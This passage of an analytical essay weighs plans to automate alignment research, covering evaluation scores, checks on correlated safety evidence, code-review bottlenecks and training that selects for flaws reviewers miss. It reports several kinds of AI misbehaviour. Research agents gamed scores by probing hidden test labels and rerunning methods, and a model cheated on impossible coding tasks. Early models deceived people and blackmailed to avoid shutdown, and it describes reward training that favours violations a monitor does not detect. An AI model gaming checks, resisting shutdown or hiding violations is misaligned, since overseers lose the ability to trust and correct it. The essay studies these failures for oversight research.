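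Leike also argued that much alignment research now comes with a score. To measure how a model behaves, one AI puts it in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent by harming people, and another AI judges its response. Leike calls this measure very imperfect but the best available, and found it useful in making Anthropic's models safer during 2025. To measure the safeguards around a model, AI attackers try to get past them. For research on how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, the score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

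PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The teacher is a weak model that labels training examples for a stronger model, the student. The ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student closes half the gap between teacher and ceiling, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. In areas without a score, Leike suggests writing a marking scheme, letting the AI optimise against it and rewriting it until it is hard to cheat.

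Leike also expects that people will be able to read and understand a human-level AI researcher's work, since alignment is their own field. They would not have to judge a superintelligence themselves. If people can work out how to align one, an AI of the same ability should be able to as well.

The AI might lack research taste, the ability to judge which questions and results are worth pursuing. Leike replies that researchers spend only a very small fraction of their time on such judgements, so automating the engineering would help enormously even if AI never acquired taste. The AI could also make up for poor taste by trying many ideas, keeping the most interesting findings and replicating them many times.

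Leike reports in the essay that his team focused its scalable oversight research on hard fuzzy tasks for a good part of 2025 and made little progress. He doesn't know why, but guesses that the fuzzy tasks the team has labels for don't benefit from reasoning. If people label examples by quick impression, for instance, a method that helps a model reason at length won't help much. If that's right, the failure is weak evidence about fuzzy tasks that do need reasoning. But the team seems to lack labels for those, so the guess is hard to test. For now, Leike's plan depends on making a lot of progress without solving such tasks.

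### What automated researchers have managed

The claim about measurable research has the best evidence. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model with a weak teacher. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000 by Anthropic's estimate.

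The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could label solutions without using the teacher. On coding problems, they ran the programs. They also worked out some hidden test labels by changing one answer at a time and seeing whether the score rose. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect they didn't apply the method well enough.

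In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery and leaks of private information. The agents proposed training methods for small models and tried to improve scores on several benchmarks at once. For every problem, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The team asked 28 experienced researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems, allowing up to eight hours per idea. On average, the agents surpassed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

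This comparison favours the agents, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But Leike proposed this kind of trial and error as a substitute for taste, and here it worked. Starting the agents from a researcher's idea didn't improve their results. Wen and colleagues, however, found that their agents did much better when each received a different broad direction to explore, so some human steering may still help.

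Chen and colleagues also tested, on a small scale, whether one AI could align its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on the best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. The score covered only the ten problems that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

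People still chose what to measure in these experiments. Wen and colleagues conclude that designing evaluations is becoming the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues found that agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find methods that generalised. They also warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, in which they include scalable oversight, although Leike listed it as measurable. The disagreement is partly about what PGR shows. Researchers can calculate it only for tasks with known answers, so someone still has to judge whether a method would work on other tasks. Leike (2026) acknowledged in an April post on X that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes taste to evaluate.

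That makes taste more important than the time it takes would suggest. Suppose taste takes up 5% of a researcher's week and AI makes everything else 100 times faster. Then

speed-up = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95 / 100) ≈ 17.

Seventeen times as much research would be an enormous gain, as Leike says, but taste would then take up 84% of the researcher's time, and speeding up the engineering further would hardly help. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) argues that judgement is already the main bottleneck. People have to turn a vague worry into a precise question and decide whether the question still captures the worry. In March 2026, Africa thought AI was unlikely to replace that judgement within 18 months. A bad choice can also waste more than the time spent making it, because all the work that follows may answer the wrong question.

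Leike's claim that people will be able to read the research has some support, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have spent coming up with them. But even when each idea is readable, there can be too many to check. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could inspect by rerunning them, so an AI monitor compared each method's code with a short written description. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* estimates that AIs as capable as top human experts might work more than 30 times faster than people. At that speed, reviewers would run out of time even if they could understand all the research.

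People can also understand a page and still miss its mistakes, as OpenAI's contractors did when they overlooked bugs planted in short programs. Carlsmith points out that people trust a colleague's research partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to get it right, and they may not have such evidence about an AI. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compares using AI researchers to hiring people more competent than oneself. An employer who is bad at evaluating work may think it is good when it isn't, and Shah thinks this risk is more severe with AI.

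### Ten papers and one assumption

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no AI researcher is trying to sabotage it and every paper is sound. They focus on the "overall safety assessment", an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming (secretly and strategically pursuing a goal of its own). Each generation of AI would help assess the next. If the estimate looked good enough, people would put the new AI to work, including on assessing its successor.

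Developers can't safely test a powerful AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models. They must judge how much these reveal about the real system, then combine many results whose errors may be related. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic mistakes in both steps.

They illustrate the second with ten papers that each provide evidence the new AI isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how language models behave. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the chance of scheming was 20% before the papers, or odds of 1 to 4. Each paper reports a reassuring result. If the paper's main assumption is true, a scheming AI would be half as likely as a safe one to produce that result. If the assumption is false, a scheming AI would be just as likely to produce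 it, so the paper provides no evidence. Each assumption has a 10% chance of being false.

If n papers each rest on a separate assumption, the odds of scheming become

1/4 × (0.9 × 1/2 + 0.1)ⁿ.

If they all rest on the same assumption, the odds become

1/4 × (0.9 × (1/2)ⁿ + 0.1).

Converted to probabilities, the results are:

| Papers | Chance of scheming, separate assumptions | Chance of scheming, one shared assumption |
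|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 12% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.0002% | 2.4% |

Someone who mistook the ten papers for independent evidence would underestimate the danger by a factor of about forty, even though each paper's stated reliability was accurate. If the shared assumption is false, the papers provide no evidence, and the chance of scheming is still 20%.

The last column barely changes after the first few papers, which is a problem for Leike's suggestion to replicate results many times. Replication removes errors due to chance, but every replication may rest on the same assumption. One good study of that assumption would help more. If it reduced the chance that the assumption was false from 10% to 1%, the original ten papers would bring the chance of scheming down to about 0.3%.

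Someone would have to notice the assumption first. It is easy to see when two papers use the same technique for looking inside a model, but Bowkis and colleagues expect other connections to stay hidden, because the AIs doing the research may share training data and human reviewers may share biases. A group of papers can depend on each other even when no two of them seem related. Connections can also appear suddenly. If a new AI learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. The developer could simplify the calculation by asking an AI to pick a few key papers, but would then have to trust its selection.

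Bowkis and colleagues accept that people make the same mistakes in their own research, so much depends on whether automation makes those mistakes worse. One reason they think it does is that AI makes errors human reviewers don't expect. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. They also point to the volume of AI research and to overclaiming by current models. Claude Opus 4.7, for instance, tried to cheat on 45% of a set of impossible coding tasks. They add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. They give no measurement of how badly people or AI systems misjudge a body of related safety evidence, which is the error that matters most to their argument.

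Their strongest point is that alignment researchers can't count on learning from their mistakes as physicists did, because the first serious mistake could be a catastrophe. This applies less to today's models, because developers can recover from some mistakes. Leike reports that early models trained heavily by reinforcement learning often deceived people, and that most were willing to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Anthropic then added some fairly simple training data, and such behaviour fell to essentially zero in its tests. This recovery is much weaker evidence about an AI that could do lasting damage before anyone noticed the error.

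### Why debate and decomposition fall short

Bowkis and colleagues think neither debate nor decomposition (splitting a hard question into easier ones) is good enough yet to help people assemble a safety assessment. These critics include Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent AI debate.

Bob won the debate about the alloy by finding the one faulty step. But each of the ten papers describes its own uncertainty correctly, so if the debaters narrowed their dispute to any one of them, the judge would rightly find nothing wrong. The mistake occurs when somebody combines the papers as though they were independent.

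Bob could object that all ten papers depend on one theory, and the judge could confirm this by reading them. That is a good answer whenever Bob can name the shared assumption, but the judge would still have to estimate the chance that the theory is false. In the example, changing that estimate from 1% to 10% changes the result from 0.3% to 2.5%.

Decomposition has a similar problem. Existing methods assume that a person can answer each smaller question correctly, but experts may also disagree about a smaller question, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately flawed model reveals about the new AI. Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how far this is true of alignment research.

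Much of the research they propose can be scored. One team could hide errors in a collection of papers while another tries to find them. Researchers could also test whether AI systems make good predictions about sets of related events. In another proposal, an AI would replace a large body of research with a few new studies, and its score would depend on how well a second AI could predict the original conclusions from them. Automated researchers like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment could probably start on some of this now. Both sides could therefore support many of the same experiments while disagreeing about how much confidence a growing number of good results would justify.

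### Judgement inside every task

In *Scalable oversight at Resolution*, Jacob Pfau goes further in a reply to Leike's essay, arguing that fuzzy judgement runs through the whole research process. Pfau also co-wrote the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so the two criticisms aren't independent evidence.

According to Pfau, a model that writes a new codebase makes dozens of fuzzy decisions, such as how to organise the code so that people can follow it, what to plot and which patterns to point out. Leike's remedies assume that people can find the part of the work that needs taste and check it separately. If such decisions occur throughout the work, there will be too many for people to check. Copies of one model may also make the same subtle mistake in all these decisions, whereas human research groups make different mistakes and criticise each other.

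Suppose an AI researcher writes a program to measure how honest a new model is. The model answers 800 of 1,000 questions truthfully, answers 40 falsely and evades the other 160. If the program counts evasions as honest, the model scores 96%. The score falls to 95% if the program leaves evasions out, and to 80% if it counts them as dishonest. All three versions run without errors and pass their tests. A later safety assessment might cite the 96% without mentioning the evasions.

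In the discussion below the essay, Leike replied that most of these decisions arguably don't matter much. He added that people would keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice a shared error and tell the models to avoid it. This is reasonable for the first automated researchers, and many decisions about code or plots are harmless, but a reviewer usually has to look at a decision to know whether it is harmless. Leike agreed that poor performance on fuzzy tasks is one of the plan's biggest weak points.

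Chen and colleagues' experiment offers some support to each side. Their agents had a clear score to improve, but 39 of the 1,601 attempts involved cheating, and in 26 of those an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier result. One agent described this as replication. Whether rerunning a method is replication or cheating depends on why the agent does it and how it reports the result, so even this task involved a fuzzy judgement. But the researchers did catch these cases, and none of the methods they reported came from them. They used Claude Opus 4.8 both to run the agents and to confirm suspected cheating, so it may have missed some cases.

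If Pfau is right, evaluators in a single domain can run short of more than one thing. The honesty program is a coding task, but more reading time wouldn't settle how to count evasions, and it might take years to learn which way of counting best predicted the model's behaviour. The billing program may contain similar decisions about how to treat customers who dispute an invoice. Research that aimed only to speed up review in coding, and studied missing feedback only in strategic advice, would leave these decisions unexamined.

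Carlsmith's three kinds can still be useful despite this objection if people apply them to individual claims instead of whole projects. Tests can show that the honesty program runs, but whether its score fairly measures honesty is partly a conceptual question. Hardly any project is then purely checkable, so automating "the checkable research first" means handing AI some conceptual decisions from the start.

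How much this matters depends on how often small decisions change a conclusion, and nobody in this dispute has measured that. A laboratory could do so by giving the same brief to several research teams that work separately and comparing their conclusions. Wide disagreement would support Pfau, while agreement would support Leike, provided that the teams weren't all copies of the same model.

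## Which limits already bind in practice

There is now a good deal of evidence about how evaluators cope when AI increases their workload. Most of it is about code, because engineers' tools record the time of each submission, review and merge, while science and business advice leave far fewer records.

### Code review under load

The largest data set comes from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used it to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them later or not at all. In the August version, which covers 718 firms, coding agents led firms to write 30% more lines of code and open 23% more pull requests (proposed changes that a colleague reviews before they join the program). Finished work barely rose, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than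 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to a bottleneck in code review.

They updated the paper in November with data on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms, running to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the new estimates:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
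| Finished jobs | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Time in active review | +58.5% |
| Comments per pull request | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |

Reviewers also send more work back. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary of the August version, reports that reviewers requested changes on 13% of pull requests before agents and about 25% after, and that the average pull request did not get significantly larger. If that's right, reviewers have more pull requests to check, and the average one needs more repair.

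Woodruff had expected overworked reviewers to approve changes without reading them, and takes these results as evidence that they read more carefully instead. But if review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, labour per pull request rose by only about 6%. During much of the extra time in active review, the author may have been fixing the code or the reviewer may have been busy with something else.

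The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly, which suggests that reviewers still catch most of what they used to. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that the paper has no data on production outages.

Other data also show that gains in writing code shrink before the software is finished. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 500,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Pipeline Mag reports that autonomous agents raised the number of saved changes by 240% but software releases by only 30%.

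The increase in code was larger at Meta. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the lines of code in each change merged by a person grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If both figures describe the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as much code for others to review. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

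Some organisations don't let a review queue build up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a mid-sized software company that told its engineers to double their output with AI. Review load rose in step with output, and AI review largely replaced human review.

Reviewers in open-source projects seem to be spreading their attention more thinly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public repositories of AI research code. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%, while the number of review comments per thousand lines roughly halved. These figures suggest that reviewers wrote more comments but spread them over nearly three times as much code.

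AI agents may not be the cause of laxer code review. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but equally so in repositories without agents. A simple before-and-after comparison of open-source reviews therefore can't show that AI caused the change. AI could still be responsible, because developers in the comparison group may have been using it in ways that left no trace.

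### Hours or understanding

Long queues show that review capacity is short, but not what reviewers are short of. A reviewer may be slow because forty changes are waiting or because they can't understand the current one.

The best evidence on this question comes from Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, who interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at Microsoft. They asked how often reviewers met particular problems and whether the problems had become more or less common since colleagues began writing code with AI. The first three problems below are mostly about time and the last three mostly about understanding:

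| Problem | Meet it at least half the time | More common now | Less common now |
|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| A poorly explained change took extra time to understand | 34% | 42% | 25% |
| The code was subtly wrong | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain or justify the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

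Problems of time are more common, and fewer people say they have eased. The two kinds of problem also overlap, since a poorly explained change takes longer to review. In the survey, 31% said that missing reasoning they needed for an effective review had become more common, and 33% said it had become less common. For most reviewers, then, a missing explanation seems to lengthen the review without making it impossible.

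In some cases from the interviews, the limit was knowledge of the product rather than time. In one, an AI's fix for a fault in an email program would have broken the way people view their mail almost all of the time. The team realised this only after merging the change. Reviewers told Newman and colleagues that such changes often pass their tests and that only someone who knows the product can see the harm.

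AI has also made a colleague's track record less useful to code reviewers. They used to check changes less closely when the colleague's code usually worked. Now they can't tell how much of a change that colleague wrote or even read, so they need more time to review it. One reviewer said every change needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

In the survey, people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, even though 78% of those asked said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Newman and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people with heavy loads turn to AI, and the correlation can't show how they would have fared without it. Only about 40% of respondents received the questions about keeping up, but that is still a large sample. The result is only a warning against judging a review tool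 by whether its users say it makes them faster.

Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton found that people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. Woodruff concludes that a firm can't clear its review queue just by hiring, because its capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system. For the billing program, a second engineer would relieve the shortage only after learning how the program works. This shortage of expertise is milder than the chemist's, since a competent engineer can learn a program in weeks or months. The 82.8% figure shows that firms seldom use reviewers who don't know the code, but not that such reviewers would do badly.

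*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports some evidence of both shortages from a smaller survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. In it, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it benefits from the first figure. Neither complaint is new. In a 2016 Microsoft study cited in *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026), 911 developers ranked getting timely feedback, the size of changes and understanding the reason for a change as their three main difficulties.

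Meta has treated the shortage as one of reviewers' time. Its RADAR system approves low-risk code changes without a human reviewer and has merged more than 331,000 of them. Adams and colleagues report that engineers later reversed these changes a third as often as others, and that they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Much of the difference must come from which changes RADAR accepts. In the paper's example, Meta's risk model flags the riskiest 10% of changes, which catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes are then 13.5 times as likely as the rest to cause an incident, whoever reviews them. The comparison therefore can't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person would, but it suggests that people were spending many hours on changes that hardly needed human review.

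RADAR also shows that coding suffers little from a lack of feedback. Meta lets one class of AI-written changes through only if the instructions that generated them have caused no production incidents in the past 60 days. Boards get too little feedback on strategic advice to apply such a rule to their advisers.

To identify the binding limit, a study would have to give some reviewers more time and others more knowledge, then count the faults each group missed. None of these studies did that. The closest is OpenAI's experiment, in which contractors missed many planted bugs even with plenty of time. In the field evidence on coding, lack of time is slightly more widespread than lack of knowledge about the particular program.

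### Science with and without a proof checker

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every bounded operator on a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself, leaving aside trivial cases. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

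A person who could never have found the operator, or even followed the argument, can rely on that result, so where a checker exists, a lack of expertise no longer prevents people from accepting a proof. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question, but mathematicians had stated the question precisely long before, so there is much less room for error than in a specification for the billing program. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) lists other open problems that AI agents have solved, including the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, whose solution also came with a formal proof. In some cases, the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical expertise.

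Most of science has no such checker. Theoretical physics is an instructive case because it is so close to mathematics. Chandra and colleagues asked specialists for research calculations with unpublished answers and collected 50. Each would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3.

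Astra's score looked worse at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they checked with the specialists who had set the problems, the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answers proved right in every such case.

This is good evidence that specialists have become unreliable judges of such work, but it doesn't quite show that they lack the knowledge, because they could find the error once somebody told them there was one. A disagreement with the model was enough to alert them, and it took them no effort to get. However, the method misses errors that the specialist and the model share, because a matching answer gives no reason to look again. If a specialist and Astra had both taken the same faulty formula from the literature, they would have agreed and the answer would have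 counted as correct.

Errors in answer keys are common in physics. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert review of questions from well-known tests. In a set of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, reviewers traced 98 rejected questions to their causes:

| Cause | Questions |
|---|---|
| An error in the question or its official answer | 86 |
| An error by the automatic grader | 4 |
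| An error by the model | 8 |

Leaving out the faulty questions raised one model's average score from 47% to 79%. In another set, on the physics of materials, 30 of 50 expert-written questions had errors. Writing exam questions is rarely anyone's main job, so haste could explain many of these errors. That makes them weaker evidence about expertise than the corrected solutions in TheoPhysEval. But a developer who had trained a model on those answer keys would have penalized it for correct answers.

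A numerical answer is also the easiest part of a physics paper to judge. *PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark built from recent theoretical papers, is based on the premise that matching numbers don't establish that an argument is valid. In its tests, models given computational tools made substantially fewer calculation errors but about as many conceptual errors. As tools remove the mistakes that anyone with a computer can detect, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will take a physicist to find.

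Chandra and colleagues also note that a calculation with a checkable answer appears only late in research, after someone has built a theory, found a worthwhile question to ask about it and turned that question into something calculable. In their experience, which they say they can't quantify, current agents are poor at choosing problems and at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the first proves too hard. Astra could probably have produced or corrected the director's number for the alloy in an afternoon, but the director would still need a physicist or an experiment to judge whether the equations describe the alloy.

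### A discovery that experts could not settle

More expertise alone would not have settled one dispute in biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new system of enzymes resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said it was essentially the same as an unpublished finding that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN (2026) covered the dispute in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Mestre suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but he did not allege deliberate copying. Anthropic replied, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026), that it had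 not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not see them.

An evaluator of this work has at least three things to judge. The first is whether the enzymes exist, which specialists can check by looking at the DNA. The second is what the enzymes are for, which was still unknown in early October. Finding out takes laboratory work, so biologists were waiting for feedback. The third is whether Claude made the discovery, and did so independently. Even a leading biochemist could not determine this from the published result, because it depends on records of the search and of what went into the model, most of which only Anthropic holds.

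That last shortage fits none of the three limits well. Reading time and expertise would help only someone with access to the records, and no future result will reveal where the idea came from. The idea's origin matters beyond credit, because a laboratory deciding how far to trust AI researchers wants to know what they can do alone. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the discovery is weaker evidence of their independent ability than it seemed.

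The evidence from science therefore supports part of the forecast. Expertise is already short where no checker or quick experiment exists. The delays in coding are also recent, since they followed the spread of coding agents, so the evidence does not clearly show that coding ran into trouble before science did.

### Business advice and what it earned

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues report a field trial of AI business advice in Kenya. They recruited 640 small-business owners and randomly chose half to receive an adviser based on GPT-4, which answered questions over WhatsApp. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, the businesses included food stalls, farms and car washes, the trial ran from May to November 2023, and 80% of the owners had never used generative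 AI.

On average, the adviser had no detectable effect on revenues and profits. But owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while those whose businesses were doing badly ended up about 8% worse off. The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they chose different suggestions and carried them out differently.

A panel that read the two groups' conversations would have had little reason to rate one set above the other, yet one group gained from the advice and the other lost. Anyone who evaluates advice by reading it could judge the text fairly and still predict its results poorly, because the results depended on who received it.

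The split also suggests that expertise was the binding limit. If nobody could tell good advice from bad before the results came in, the stronger owners should have been no better at choosing between suggestions, but apparently they were. However, part of their advantage may have come from execution. An owner might correctly see that a discount would bring in customers and then run out of stock. The comparison is also between subgroups, which makes it less reliable than the trial's main result.

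Feedback was scarce even in these favourable conditions. A car wash can see a change in its takings within days, and the researchers had hundreds of businesses to compare. In a simple comparison of two equal groups with 640 businesses altogether, the smallest average effect that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is

2.8 × 2 / √640 ≈ 0.22 standard deviations.

The gap between the stronger and weaker owners was 0.27 standard deviations, or about 23 percentage points, so the 0.22 threshold corresponds to a change in performance of nearly a fifth. The researchers could lower that threshold by using data on each business's earlier performance. Still, a trial of this size could easily miss a 5% increase in profits, which would make an adviser well worth having.

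The manufacturer's board gets much less feedback, because it can try Brazil only once and must wait three years for the result. But the Kenyan result gives some reason to hope that experienced directors can pick out the better suggestions in a memo before any sales figures arrive. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a newer one might give weak owners fewer suggestions that could hurt them, or make those suggestions more persuasive. A trial could test whether owners recognize good advice in advance by asking them to rate each suggestion on the day it arrives and then tracking their profits. If strong owners' ratings predicted profits and weak owners' ratings didn't, expertise would be the more urgent shortage. If nobody's ratings predicted profits, there would be a much stronger case that the more urgent shortage is feedback.

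### Whether the hard form has arrived

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger argues that nobody has yet had to face the difficult version of oversight. Overseeing a system less capable than oneself should be fairly easy, because a person can read the transcript, see whether anything was wrong and fix the cause. Oversight becomes difficult when the system's actions are too complex to understand and its faults too subtle to catch, which leaves people with no reliable ground truth to train against.

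Hubinger judged that people could still understand what a model was doing by reviewing it directly. Help from another model was very useful with some transcripts, but only because the model did so much that they were long. Overseers were therefore short of time but not yet of expertise.

This supports the first step of the forecast and comes from someone who works on the problem, but the essay dates from around the end of 2025. Since then, specialists have had to correct their own physics after a model's output contradicted it. Hubinger could fairly reply that they understood the correction when they saw it, and that the essay is about noticing bad behaviour, which can be easier than checking physics. For example, a transcript in which a model deletes a failing test looks suspicious even to people who couldn't have written the program. The reply is weaker when the bad behaviour is in the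 physics itself, such as when a model deliberately uses a convenient but invalid approximation. The chemist reading the alloy derivation could not tell that from an honest mistake or from sound work.

The essay also bears on when strategic work will matter. Hubinger saw little training on tasks that require pursuing goals in the real world over a long period, such as running a company, but thought developers were clearly moving that way. One sign was Vending-Bench, a test in which a model has to run a business profitably. This fits the assumption that companies will hand over their large decisions later than their code. But Hubinger was judging what developers were doing at the time, and did not address how much informal advice managers were already taking from chatbots.

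Hubinger does not conclude that work on the hard form can wait. One reason is that AI systems may need a lot of human help with it when it arrives, and people who have never worked on the problem would be poorly prepared to give that help or judge the systems' progress.

### Failures that nobody records

The forecast's claim about what runs out in coding has more support than its claims about science and strategic advice. Reviewers have too few hours for the code they receive, and they report this themselves. The claim about science holds for work that neither a proof checker nor a quick experiment can test. In strategic advice, feedback is clearly scarce, but the only trial with measured results suggests that expertise matters at least as much.

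The claim about which domain goes first is much weaker, because the evidence for it depends on people noticing failures. Suppose evaluators in each field wrongly accept 100 pieces of bad work in a year, and that somebody discovers 60 of the mistakes in code, 20 in science and 2 in strategic advice:

| Field | Bad work accepted | Discovered within the year | Never recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 60 | 40 |
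| Science | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Strategic advice | 100 | 2 | 98 |

In this invented example, evaluators are equally bad in all three fields, yet ranking the fields by recorded failures would put code first, science second and strategy last, the same order as the forecast. The problem would remain even if the real numbers were very different, because failures go unnoticed in fields that lack feedback.

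The evidence within coding has a similar bias. Jellyfish can measure to the minute how long a change waited, but no tool records that a reviewer approved a change without understanding it. Time would therefore look like the main shortage even if lack of understanding were a bigger problem. The Microsoft survey partly avoids this bias because it uses people's own accounts, but reviewers can report only confusion they noticed.

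The obvious remedy is to plant errors, as OpenAI did for code, and researchers could do the same for physics derivations at moderate expense. Planting errors in strategic advice is harder because everyone would have to agree, once they saw the error, that it was one. An arithmetic mistake in the demand estimate would qualify, but a bad choice of country might not.

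## Whether training against reviewers changes the order

Planted errors have another weakness in every field, because the tester chooses which kinds to plant and a trained model may make other kinds. Developers train models partly on people's approval, which removes the errors that reviewers notice, leaves the ones they miss, and may add more of the ones they miss. Because the remaining errors aren't random, a tester who measures how many a reviewer misses may not be able to forecast which limit each field will reach first. Reviewers could start to fail in a field where they had been reliable in every earlier test.

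### Ten rounds of approval

Suppose the manufacturer's AI system writes 100 changes to the billing program. Sixty are sound. Twenty have an obvious flaw, such as a crash on an empty invoice, and 20 have a subtle one, such as a rounding error that appears only when a customer pays in two currencies. The reviewer catches 90% of the obvious flaws and 20% of the subtle ones.

The developer trains the system on the approved changes, so each kind of change becomes more or less common depending on how often the reviewer approved it. If a kind makes up a share s of all changes and the reviewer approves a fraction a of that kind, its share in the next round is

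s × a / (approval rate for all changes).

The result depends on how the reviewer treats sound work. One reviewer might approve all of it. Another might approve only 70%, because an honest change sometimes comes with a note that it doesn't handle some case, and the reviewer sends it back. The table gives the number of flawed changes in every 100:

| Rounds of training | Obvious flaws, all sound work approved | Subtle flaws, all sound work approved | Obvious flaws, 70% of sound work approved | Subtle flaws, 70% of sound work approved |
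|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 21 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 33 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 56 |

At the start, either reviewer catches 22 of the 40 flaws, or 55%. After three rounds, nearly every remaining flaw is subtle, and the same reviewer working the same hours catches about 20% of them. A test that used the untrained system's flaws would overstate the reviewer's catch rate by a factor of almost three.

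With the first reviewer, the work still improves because sound changes always do better than flawed ones. The second reviewer approves subtly flawed changes 80% of the time and sound ones only 70% of the time, so training favours the flawed ones. After ten rounds, more than half of the changes have a subtle flaw, but the approval rate has risen from 60% to 76%, so a developer who watched only that rate would think the system was getting better.

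Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, describes a similar condition for safety rules. Training favours breaking a rule if doing so earns more reward on average than obeying it, even after penalties for violations a monitor detects. A system can then become less safe with more training because it gets better at avoiding detection.

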